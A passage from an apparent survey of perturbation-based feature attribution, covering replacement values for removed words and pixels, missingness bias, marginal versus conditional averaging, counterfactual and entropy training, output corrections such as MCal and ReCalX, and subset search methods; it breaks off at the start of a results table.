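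For example, suppose a researcher trains the network twice from different random starts, and both versions give 0.95 to the correct label for "superb" and for "dreadful". For the mask token, the first version gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9. Both words then have an importance of 0.45 in the first version, but in the second, "superb" has an importance of 0.05 and "dreadful" 0.85. Even if the two versions agreed on every word in the dictionary, the second would appear to rely heavily on negative words and hardly at all on positive ones.

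The argument depends on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues propose but do not test. An engineer responsible for a particular network may well want to know about its quirks, whatever their origin. Random initialization also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, as the paper acknowledges, so the difference between ordinary and altered inputs is one of degree. The argument is most convincing when a score depends on an output that training did not shape, as in the dictionary example, and less convincing when one word is removed from a long review. It applies equally to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which use the same kind of altered input.

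### Missingness bias

Unfamiliar inputs often shift predictions in a consistent direction, so averaging over many examples does not reduce the distortion as it would if the shifts were random. In 2022, Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift towards certain classes that the replacement value itself causes.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to detect tumours in brain scans. The model correctly labels one full scan "tumor". When they black out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, blacking out patches pushes the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spare the central patches, where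 a tumour is most likely to be.

If a model associates black regions with healthy scans, blacking out harmless tissue on a scan with a tumour lowers the probability of "tumour", so leave-one-out gives that tissue credit for the diagnosis. On a healthy scan, blacking out almost any region raises the probability of "healthy", so the regions that supported the correct answer can score zero or less.

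Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x')) \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a clean input and $x'$ is an input from which each part has been removed with some fixed probability. $\text{Class}(\cdot)$ is a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, so its average gives the frequency of each predicted class. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same. If a network predicts "healthy" for half of the clean scans and for 90 per cent of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

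A replacement can have a value of zero and still be harmful, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Some shifts are also not distortions, since random removal will sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer to what remains.

Changing the replacement value did not reliably help. Sridhar and colleagues tried using the average pixel value instead of black, and deleting words instead of inserting a placeholder, but the results varied by dataset. They prefer to correct the network's outputs afterwards. They also warn that a dishonest developer can exploit the unusual inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender from tests like these.

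### Fixed replacements for words and pixels

The simplest way to remove a token from text is to delete it and close the gap. Every remaining token is then a real word, but words that were far apart become neighbours. Deleting three words from "never dull and always funny" can leave "never funny", which contradicts the review. The network's output may be reasonable for the new phrase, but it does not measure what the three missing words contributed.

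Setting a token's embedding to the zero vector keeps the other words in their positions. However, no word has this embedding, so the network's response to it is largely a side effect of training on other inputs.

The mask token is less unusual for networks that were trained with it. BERT, which researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, was first trained to predict words hidden by mask tokens. Hase and colleagues still count masked inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD) because they compare inputs with the fine-tuning data, which doesn't contain mask tokens.

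They also introduced a replacement that changes the calculation instead of the text. In a transformer such as BERT, each layer computes a token's new hidden state by mixing information from the other tokens. An attention mask is a list of ones and zeros that controls which tokens may contribute. Software normally uses it to exclude the padding that brings short texts up to a common length. Setting a word's entry to zero prevents other tokens from using its information. This is probably the closest a standard network comes to running with a word missing, but it works only in networks with attention.

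For images, the usual replacement is a single colour. Zero means black or grey, depending on how the software scales the pixels. A person sees a grey rectangle as covering something up, but a network processes it as a grey object with sharp edges. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested several replacements by filling a whole image with each one. An image without information should give every class nearly the same score, but for most of the replacements the network confidently predicted particular classes.

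They studied eleven replacements, including single values (zero, the mean and the median), random noise, local changes such as shuffling pixels or averaging over a neighbourhood, and filters that keep only some of the image's spatial frequencies. Local averaging blurs the image, which avoids hard edges but keeps the colours and rough shapes, so a network that recognises a beach by its large areas of blue and yellow would lose very little.

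Another option is generative infilling, where a second network fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings, so the altered image looks natural. Picard and colleagues explain how this can fail, using the well-known example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a researcher removes the snow, the infilling network paints it back. The prediction stays the same, so the snow appears not to matter even though the classifier relies on it. Removing the dog instead makes the network fill the space with more snow, which adds to the evidence that the classifier uses. Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image.

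### Averaging over plausible values

An infilled patch or word is only one guess at what might have been there, so many methods instead run the network on a range of possible values and average the outputs. This requires a distribution for the missing values, and two choices are common.

As before, $S$ is the set of features to keep. Let $x_S$ be their values in the input, and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining features as random variables. Marginal averaging draws the missing values from the dataset without regard to the values that stay:

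$$u_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the values that stay:

$$u_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

Marginal averages are easy to estimate. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, draws $n$ rows $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$ from the training data and copies only feature $i$ from each of them into the input. The importance of the feature is

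$$\text{Imp}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x_{-i}, z_i^{(s)}\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the input's other features. This is leave-one-out with a sample of real values as the replacement. Conditional averages need some model of how the features depend on one another, which may itself be wrong.

The two averages are equal when the features are independent, but the attributions can differ a great deal when the features are correlated. For example, a lending model might score applicants by income alone, without using education. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average and have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is 2 above average on both gets a score of 2.

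When education is 2, the expected income is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Removing income therefore lowers the score to 0 under marginal averaging, but only to 1.6 under conditional averaging. The table gives the results for three of the summaries introduced earlier.

| Summary | Marginal: income, education | Conditional: income, education |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 2, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| Add one feature to an empty input | 2, 0 | 2, 1.6 |
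| Shapley value | 2, 0 | 1.2, 0.8 |

Marginal averaging gives education zero credit in every row, which correctly describes the model. Under conditional averaging, the Shapley value gives education 40 per cent of the credit, even though the model never uses it, because education is informative about income whenever income is missing. Leave-one-out correctly gives education zero credit, since income is still present when education is removed. However, it gives income too little credit, only 0.4, because education reveals most of what income would have contributed.

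Marginal averaging can create unrealistic inputs, sometimes pairing this applicant's education of 2 with an income of −2. With a correlation of 0.8, a gap that large is more than six standard deviations from the average gap, so the training data would contain almost no such people. These inputs do no harm here because the model ignores education. A model that used both features would have to extrapolate, and the confound described by Hooker and colleagues would return.

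Conditional averaging avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values, but it cannot detect differences between models that appear only outside the data. If income and education were always equal, a model that read only income and a model that read only education would give the same outputs on every real applicant. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit equally between the two features for both models. Marginal averaging would credit the right feature in each case, but only by running the models on made-up applicants whose income and education differ.

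Covert and colleagues favor conditional averaging, arguing that no other approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. Suppose $f$ gives the probability of a label when all the features are known. When only some are known, the probability must be the average of $f$ over the possible values of the rest, weighted by how likely those values are given the known features. Conditional averaging is therefore the right choice if $u(S)$ is supposed to be the best prediction from the features in $S$. The axioms do not require it for the different question of what the model does when one of its inputs changes.

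Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, count an attribution as valid only if the distribution of the real data supports it. This rules out any method that mixes an input's values with values from other rows. They accept that such methods describe the model over the whole space of possible inputs, but consider this of limited practical use.

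Li and Ting's own method never runs the model on an altered input. It takes the model's predictions for a dataset and compares how common a feature's value is among examples in the predicted class with how common it is among the rest. This avoids the OOD problem completely, but it can't show which features the model uses. If the lending model approved everyone above a certain income and ignored education, a high level of education would still be more common among approved applicants and would receive a high score. Li and Ting describe it as an advantage that the method can run on the true labels with no classifier, but this also shows how far their scores are from describing a particular model's calculation.

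Oh measured how much the choice affects the results, using random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on six tabular datasets. The conditional version drew replacements from the rows most similar to the input. Oh then compared the two rankings of features on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 for medical insurance costs but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices. The largest changes involved strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. Oh judged similarity on only two features, so a fuller conditional average could differ more.

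For strongly correlated features, Oh recommends reporting both the marginal and conditional results. This is good advice if the report also includes an explanation of what each one means. The marginal result is the relevant one for an auditor checking whether a model uses education, because the conditional Shapley value would wrongly suggest that it does.

### Five text replacements compared

Hase and colleagues compared five replacements: cutting tokens out, the zero vector, the mask token, the attention mask, and averaging over words suggested by a language model. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a related network, with ten random seeds each on two datasets, the SNLI sentence pairs described earlier and SST-2, a version of the film-review sentences with only positive and negative labels. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and recorded the fall in accuracy.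 The tokens removed were the same for all five replacements, so any difference in accuracy comes from the replacement used.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement.

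That last result is surprising because averaging should perform best in theory. If a classifier's probabilities are correct and the suggestions follow the true distribution of missing words, the average is the best possible prediction from the words that remain. The 10-point deficit means that at least one of these conditions fails badly. The suggestions are the likelier cause, since a general language model has to guess up to four-fifths of a sentence at once, and its guesses can introduce new sentiment. Even a fluent completion may therefore lead the classifier to the wrong label.

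Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered inputs are to the network. This is reasonable for the four fixed replacements, which add no new words, but less so for averaging, where accuracy can fall because the completed text means something different. They recommend using the attention mask or the mask token, which is sound advice for networks trained in the ordinary way. When networks are trained on altered inputs, the differences between replacements almost disappear.

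### The case for and against input marginalisation

The comparison above removed many words at once. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalisation, an averaging method for when only one word is missing. They argued that replacing a word with a zero vector or an unknown-word token makes the text unrealistic and the scores unreliable. Their method hides the word, uses BERT to predict likely substitutes, and averages the classifier's output over them. The name is a little confusing because BERT predicts the substitutes from the rest of the sentence, which makes the average conditional. They reported that the method gave more accurate explanations than the older replacements.

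Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced that result and then questioned it. The published measurements covered one dataset and used one evaluation score, which also relied on BERT to replace words. When Pham and colleagues scored the explanations by deleting words instead, input marginalisation came last among four methods and deletion came first. Each score favours the explanation method that removes words the same way.

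They therefore turned to other tests. In one, they deleted the words each method ranked most important from all the data, retrained the classifier, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method chose better. With 10 per cent of the words deleted, accuracy on SST-2 was 74.59 per cent for words chosen by cutting, 76.22 per cent for words chosen by input marginalisation, and 89.22 per cent for random words, so both methods do find words that matter. The five other comparisons of the two methods showed no statistically significant difference. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the more realistic replacement finds important words better.

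Their main theoretical objection follows from the formula. Let $p$ be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, and let $\bar f$ be the classifier's average output over the other suggestions. The change in output is then

$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\big] = (1-p)\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big).$$

Since both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the change cannot exceed $1-p$ for any classifier. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, because few other words come before "air balloons". Its importance is therefore at most 0.0003. Input marginalisation compares log-odds instead of probabilities, which can magnify a tiny change when the classifier is almost certain, but the score usually stays close to zero.

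Such words are common. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time, usually with high confidence. Pham and colleagues also replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, which should change an explanation completely. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero in all three attempts. On SST-2, the sign of a word's score changed 62.27 per cent of the time under input marginalisation and 71.41 per cent under cutting.

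"Hot" gets a low conditional score because it adds almost nothing for a reader who already has "air balloons", just as income was discounted in the lending example. Pham and colleagues call this a major flaw, and it is one if the score is supposed to show which words the classifier relies on. Kim and colleagues wanted a better measure of a word's importance to the classifier, but the score cannot provide that for a predictable word.

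Another reason for the lack of improvement is that removing one word lowers accuracy only slightly. Pham and colleagues measured this drop, in percentage points, on SST film reviews, e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations), and MultiRC, which has much longer texts.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Replace one token using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
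| Delete many tokens at random (about half) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

They take the small numbers in the first row as a reason to doubt that single-word erasure needs realistic replacements. But accuracy is a blunt measure here because it reflects only changes in the predicted label. Importance scores are differences in probability, which a replacement can shift considerably without changing the label.

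The last row comes from the altered text that LIME uses, where realistic words did help. When Pham and colleagues filled all the gaps with BERT's top suggestions, LIME's rankings improved slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though they agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important. This is compatible with the poor result for averaging in the five-way comparison, because a completed sentence can mislead a classifier on a single review and still help LIME rank the words over a thousand altered copies.

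### Removing information or staying realistic

A good replacement would destroy the information in a region and leave the rest of the input looking normal. Picard and colleagues tested whether any of their eleven image replacements does both, mainly using ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They measured the loss of information by how far the network's raw class scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities) fell as the replacement covered more of the image. They measured unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and the nearest representation of a real image.

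None of the replacements did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the distribution of real images.

The measurements may exaggerate the conflict. A class score can fall because evidence is gone or because the image looks strange, a confound that Hooker and colleagues describe. A replacement that merely disrupts the network could therefore appear to remove a lot of information while also scoring as unfamiliar. But measurement probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. Realistic content tends to restore what the researcher removed, as in the snow example, and a patch that ignores its surroundings will usually clash with them.

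Picard and colleagues propose a replacement designed for one particular network. They start from the average strength $r$ of each spatial frequency in the dataset, and adjust the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall, to solve

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. At a perfect solution, the last layer receives only zeros, so the image gives no evidence for any class. Patches of this image removed more information than the other replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

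This success is partly by design, because the optimisation works on the same internal representation that the distance measure uses. The optimised image also does not look realistic, and a patch of it in the middle of a photograph still has edges. The search is not guaranteed to find the best solution either. The results do show that what counts as empty depends on the network. The optimised images varied greatly between networks, and Picard and colleagues hold that no single image could be empty for all of them.

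## Preparing the model for missing inputs

A replacement value distorts predictions because the network was not trained on inputs that contain it. Researchers can change the network to handle missing inputs, or correct its outputs, instead of looking for a better value. The explanation then describes a changed model, which is a problem for only some purposes.

### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues proposed counterfactual training, which doubles each training batch by adding an incomplete copy of every text. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label as the full text. For a text $x$ with label $y$ and an incomplete copy $\tilde{x}$, training minimises

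$$-\log f(y \mid x) - \log f(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Keeping the label may seem wrong, since a positive review that has lost the word "superb" may contain nothing positive. Hase and colleagues answer that the best a network can do with such a text is to predict from the words that remain, knowing that others are missing. The loss function encourages this. Let $q$ be the proportion of positive reviews among those that produce a certain fragment, and let $p$ be the network's probability of "positive" for it. The average loss on the fragment is

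$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. A fragment that comes equally often from positive and negative reviews should therefore get 0.5.

The training also gives the replacement value a meaning. In the earlier example of a network that classifies single words, the output for the mask token was arbitrary because no training example contained it. If the training data also paired the mask token with the label of each word it replaced, the network would learn to output the proportion of positive words in the dictionary for that token, regardless of its random initialization.

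Hase and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with ten random seeds for each of four replacements, leaving out averaging because it was too slow. They then removed random tokens from the test sentences. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on these sentences by up to 22.9 percentage points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared, except for a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector when 80 per cent of the tokens were missing. Training with thousands of zero vectors teaches a network to treat them as missing words, which ordinary training does not do.

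Preparing the model for missing inputs reduced its accuracy on full texts slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest drop was 1.46 points, on a dataset of medical trial reports where the margin of error was about 3 points. Accuracy on a fact-checking dataset rose by 0.06 points.

These gains are for random removal, but an explanation method chooses which tokens to remove. Matching it exactly would require training on the fragments it selects, which Hase and colleagues estimate could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the network. They tried this on a small scale, for example only in the last pass through the training data. The selected fragments kept changing as the network changed, and the resulting explanation scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary networks, which suggests that this training made the networks less robust than random removal does. The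 incomplete copies also never keep more than half of the tokens, while leave-one-out on a twenty-word sentence keeps 95 per cent. A network trained on full texts and half texts can probably handle that case easily, but it is still outside the training data.

### Training for uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also trained on fragments, but with a different target. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortest fragments that preserved the prediction, and fine-tuned the network to maximise

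$$\sum_{(x, y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on full inputs. The second trains the network to make uncertain predictions on the fragments by rewarding entropy, $H$, which is highest when the network gives every label the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 or less.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
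| Accuracy on full inputs, before and after (%) | 77.41, 78.03 | 85.71, 85.72 | 61.61, 61.54 |
| Average fragment length, before and after (words) | 2.27, 4.97 | 1.50, 2.20 | 2.30, 2.87 |

The fragment for the question about Astor's money grew from "did" to "spend Astor money on?", and the network's confidence on the fragment fell from 0.91 to 0.52. With the new fragments, people's F1 score rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD, and their accuracy rose from 40.60 to 51.85 per cent on VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points for entailment and contradiction but fell by 2 for neutral pairs.

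Some of this improvement may come only from the fragments being longer. On SQuAD there is evidence of a further benefit, because workers preferred the new fragments to random deletions of the same length 62.75 per cent of the time, up from 53.70. On VQA this preference barely changed (61.60 to 61.88), so the extra length may explain the whole improvement.

When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on random fragments of the same lengths, input reduction did not produce longer fragments. A network can learn to be uncertain about typical fragments but remain overconfident on the unusual ones that a search finds. This is another reason for caution about the 22.9-point gain, which Hase and colleagues measured on random fragments.

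Counterfactual training and entropy training push the network towards different outputs for the same fragment. Suppose 90 per cent of the reviews containing "superb" are positive, and the network gives a full review 0.95. Counterfactual training moves the output for "superb" alone towards 0.9, which gives the word a sufficiency score of 0.05 and makes it look almost sufficient. If input reduction produces this fragment, entropy training pushes the output towards 0.5, where the sufficiency score is 0.45 and a search would have to keep more words. A small subset found after counterfactual training is therefore a claim about how much evidence the words carry, whereas a subset found after entropy training shows how many words the network needs before it makes a confident prediction, which depends partly on how strongly the researcher penalised confidence.

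Counterfactual training's target reflects the evidence in a fragment better than entropy training's does. Equal probabilities are correct only for a fragment that carries no information about the label, and the workers' answers showed that the SNLI fragments carried some. Entropy training is more useful for finding fragments that people can understand. Counterfactual training might not eliminate fragments such as "did", because a network can correctly give an answer a low probability and still rank it first. Hase and colleagues did not test this, because they never removed words from the question in datasets that have one.

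### Correcting the outputs of a finished network

Both kinds of training require access to the network's weights, which the users of a commercial model usually lack. Sridhar and colleagues leave the weights alone and correct the network's raw class scores, called logits. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ of an incomplete input with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a square matrix and $b$ is a vector. For four classes this is only 20 numbers. They fit them so that the corrected prediction for the incomplete input matches the class that the network predicted for the complete one. Because the damage varies with the amount removed, they fit a separate correction for each sixteenth of an image, or each tenth of a text or table, and the fitting takes a few seconds.

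This correction counteracts missingness bias by matching the average predictions on incomplete inputs to those on complete ones. At the best fit, no small change to $b$ can reduce the loss, so the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of complete inputs that the network assigned to that class. If black patches push predictions for brain scans towards "healthy", $b$ shifts them back towards the other classes. The loss is also convex, so the optimisation cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

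Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions, and the decision-tree method XGBoost for tables. MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image dataset and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one table. Retraining on incomplete inputs reduced the bias on that table to about 0.006. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but doing so on the same table raised the bias to 0.213, which suggests that a model that accepts missing values still needs to be trained to handle them.

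The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, because it compares ten or sixteen specialised corrections with one network that must handle every level of removal. As Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge, a single correction usually does worse than retraining, and on the brain scans retraining did better than even the specialised corrections. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs. Their results support this for the overall frequency of each class, which is what the measure counts. The results are weaker evidence about individual fragments, because every scan with a quarter of its patches missing gets the same correction, whichever patches those are.

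ReCalX, another output correction, deals with confidence. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, start from the usefulness of a set of features $S$, which they define as the reduction in the network's average loss when it sees $S$ instead of nothing. They prove that

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

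The first term measures how far the output for an empty input is from the true label frequencies $P_Y$. The second is the information the outputs carry about the true label $Y$ when only $S$ is present. The third is the calibration error, the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. Poor calibration when other features are missing can therefore make the features in $S$ look less useful than they are.

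ReCalX divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T(S)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T(S)}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Decker and colleagues use ten temperatures, one for each tenth of the range from nothing removed to everything removed. They fit each temperature to the true labels of 200 validation examples, with ten altered copies of each example.

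ReCalX reduced the worst calibration error at any level of removal from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer on ImageNet, with zeros in place of the removed regions. Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits one temperature on complete images, raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX also reduced the error from 0.418 to 0.013 for a ResNet50, and by 7 to 92 per cent on tabular data. Since ReCalX fits its temperatures to reduce this kind of error, its effect on the explanations is a more independent test. Decker and colleagues removed the three features ranked most important in a dataset about electricity prices and retrained the network. The loss rose by 33 per cent with the ranking from ReCalX and by 24 per cent with the original ranking.

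Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability. Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by counting predicted classes, so ReCalX cannot reduce the bias they measure. When they tried ordinary temperature scaling on the table mentioned above, the bias stayed at 0.102. With only two classes, ReCalX cannot change a leave-one-out ranking either, because every input with one part missing gets the same temperature. It can change rankings from Shapley values or LIME, which combine results from different levels of removal.

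The two methods also fit different targets. MCal uses the network's prediction on the complete input, while ReCalX uses the true label, so the targets differ when the network is wrong. If the network classifies a healthy scan as a tumour, that scan pushes MCal's fit towards predicting "tumour" on its incomplete copies, whereas ReCalX's fit uses the label "healthy". MCal's target is more suitable for explaining why the network made the mistake.

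### Tuning a network to ignore distractors

Counterfactual training removes words at random, including important ones. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, want the network to tolerate the loss of only distractors, their term for features that carry no information about the label. For example, the output of a network that distinguishes cows from camels should change when the camel is removed but not when the sky is painted over.

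Nobody knows in advance which pixels are distractors, so their method, distractor erasure tuning (DiET), alternates between two steps. It first looks for a small mask on each training image that preserves the network's output. Then it holds the masks fixed and adjusts the network to minimise

$$\| f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{new}}(\hat{x}) \|_1 + \lambda \, \| f_{\text{old}}(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x) \|_1,$$

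where $\hat{x}$ is the image with a uniform colour, close to the dataset's average, outside the mask. The first term makes the new network give the same output with and without the supposed distractors. The second keeps its outputs close to those of the original network. The masks shrink as the steps repeat.

Bhalla and colleagues added a small, barely visible patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray. The original network relied completely on the patch, so its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. DiET's masks scored 0.82 for overlap with the patches, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of four gradient-based methods, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, scored 0.53. On images of digits among distracting marks, the scores were closer, at 0.46 for DiET and 0.39 for the best gradient-based method. DiET needs the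 original network and its full training data.

### Is it still the same model?

An explanation of a retrained network may not describe the original. Hase and colleagues themselves hold that a network trained on altered inputs is a different network. They also criticise a proposal by Jethani and colleagues to judge explanations with a separate network trained on incomplete inputs, because that network may respond differently from the one that makes the decisions. The same criticism applies when someone deploys an ordinary network but explains a counterfactually trained copy.

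The lending model from the previous section scores applicants by income and ignores education, which is correlated with income. Suppose income also determines the correct score. A copy trained with inputs randomly removed learns to estimate income from education whenever income is missing, because that reduces its loss. The copy's Shapley values therefore match those from conditional averaging, which gave education 40 per cent of the credit. These values reflect the copy's real dependence on education, but they are still wrong about the deployed model.

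Two networks can make the same predictions while relying on different inputs. The two counting networks described earlier agreed on every sequence but counted different digits. Bhalla and colleagues report that their tuned networks gave the same label as the originals on at least 99.5 per cent of unaltered images, but this does not show that the tuned networks rely on the same inputs as the originals. The X-ray experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew what the original network relied on and the masks identified it. However, the experiment tested only one very strong shortcut, and a network that combines many weak clues might change more during tuning.

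Correcting the outputs changes less. Decker and colleagues argue that ReCalX is faithful to the original model because it preserves the information in the outputs, and anyone who knows the temperature can undo the correction. But the correction does change importance scores, because they are differences in probability. Suppose a two-class network gives 0.95 to a full review and 0.9 to the same review without one word. If the temperature is 1 for full reviews and 2 for reviews with a word missing, the correction lowers the second probability to 0.75 and raises the word's importance from 0.05 to 0.20. The larger number may be a better estimate of the evidence in the word, but the deployed network's confidence falls by only 0.05.

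The difference matters most in an audit. If a bank has refused someone a loan, the auditor has to explain the model that made the decision, and a retrained copy could wrongly suggest that the original model used education. An output correction is easier to defend, provided that the auditor also reports the uncorrected result. If applicants sometimes leave fields blank, the deployed model's strange response to missing inputs affects real people, so the auditor should report that response rather than remove it with a correction.

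A team that is still choosing a model can train it with incomplete inputs from the start, so that the network it explains is the one it deploys. This slightly reduces accuracy and requires more computation. The team should still check how the network handles missing inputs. For instance, a bank that must not use education should leave it out of the data altogether, because training with missing incomes can lead the network to rely on education instead.

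### Why hindsight bias remains

Even when a network responds perfectly to missing inputs, a small sufficient subset can give a misleading picture of its computation. Suppose counterfactual training has taught a network in the counting task the correct probability for every six-digit sequence with some digits hidden. For 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3, a single visible 8 makes "yes" the more likely answer, so the smallest subset that preserves "yes" is still one 8. A search that requires a probability of at least 0.95 returns the three 8s and leaves out the two 1s, because they would lower the probability. But the network counts the 1s whenever it sees the full sequence.

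ReCalX never changes a label, so it cannot help with a search that only has to preserve the label. MCal can change the label for a fragment, but the search will still favour evidence for the prediction over evidence against it. Entropy training makes the subsets longer but does not favour subsets that include opposing evidence. DiET may reinforce the omission, since it tunes the network to give the same output without the features the mask left out. Bhalla and colleagues prove that DiET recovers all the informative features under ideal conditions, but one condition is that the features are not redundant, which may not hold for a review containing both "superb" and "moving".

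Hase and colleagues reply to De Cao and colleagues that hindsight bias is no argument against searching for explanations. They argue that if the best solution to an optimisation problem is unsatisfactory, the objective is at fault. De Cao and colleagues want the tokens that the model used, but the search is for tokens that preserve the prediction. With a formal definition of "used", a search could target those tokens instead. This is a fair defence of search as a technique, but in making it Hase and colleagues concede that preserving the prediction is the wrong objective for finding out what a network used.

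## Finding the subset by search or estimating effects from gradients

A subset search usually has too many subsets to test, whatever its objective. A sentence of 25 tokens has $2^{25}$ (33,554,432) subsets, and a network that processes 1,000 inputs per second would need more than nine hours to test them all. Fixing the size of the subset in advance does not help enough with longer texts. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to keep 10 tokens out of 100, and testing them all would take the same network about 550 years.

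Researchers therefore use approximations. Some methods test only a few subsets, and others estimate the effect of a removal without running the network on the shortened input.

### Searching with a limited number of runs

Leave-one-out needs 101 runs for a text of 100 tokens, including one for the full text. The ten highest-scoring tokens then form a subset, but the scores don't measure the effect of removing the other ninety together.

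Input reduction removes tokens greedily, scoring the remaining ones again after every deletion. Going from 100 tokens to 10 takes 100 + 99 + … + 11 = 4,995 runs. Rescoring deals with some redundancy, because "superb" becomes important once "moving" is gone, but a greedy search cannot undo a deletion. Suppose a network calls a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "not bad", and a review contains both. All three words score zero at first. If the search deletes "superb", it must keep both "not" and "bad", although "superb" alone would have been enough.

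Beam search reduces this risk. With three partial solutions at each step, the same reduction takes up to 14,785 runs.

Random search draws subsets of the required size and keeps the best one. The best of 1,000 random subsets has a 95 per cent chance of being in the top 0.3 per cent, however many subsets there are. But when choosing 10 tokens out of 100, the top 0.3 per cent still contains about 50 billion subsets, and random search doesn't use the results of earlier draws to find the better ones.

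Anchors searches for a subset of the text that almost always gives the same prediction when the rest varies at random. It combines beam search with a bandit method that uses most of the model runs on promising candidates. The number of runs depends on how quickly the method can tell the candidates apart, and the subset it finds is only probably sufficient.

Hase and colleagues introduced parallel local search, which improves a random subset by small changes:

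1. Draw a random subset of the required size and score it.
2. Swap a kept token for a dropped one, and continue swapping until the result is a subset that the search has not tested.
3. Move to the new subset if its score is better. Otherwise stay with the old one.
4. Return to step 2 until the runs are used up.

Ten of these searches run in parallel, with 100 runs each. A single search can get stuck at a subset that no small change improves. Starting from ten places reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

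### What 1,000 runs can find

Hase and colleagues gave most methods about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They used BERT on 500 texts from each dataset and removed tokens with the attention mask. The table shows each method's scores, in percentage points, for an ordinary network on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. The times are for 500 medical trial reports, the longest texts.

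| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Time |
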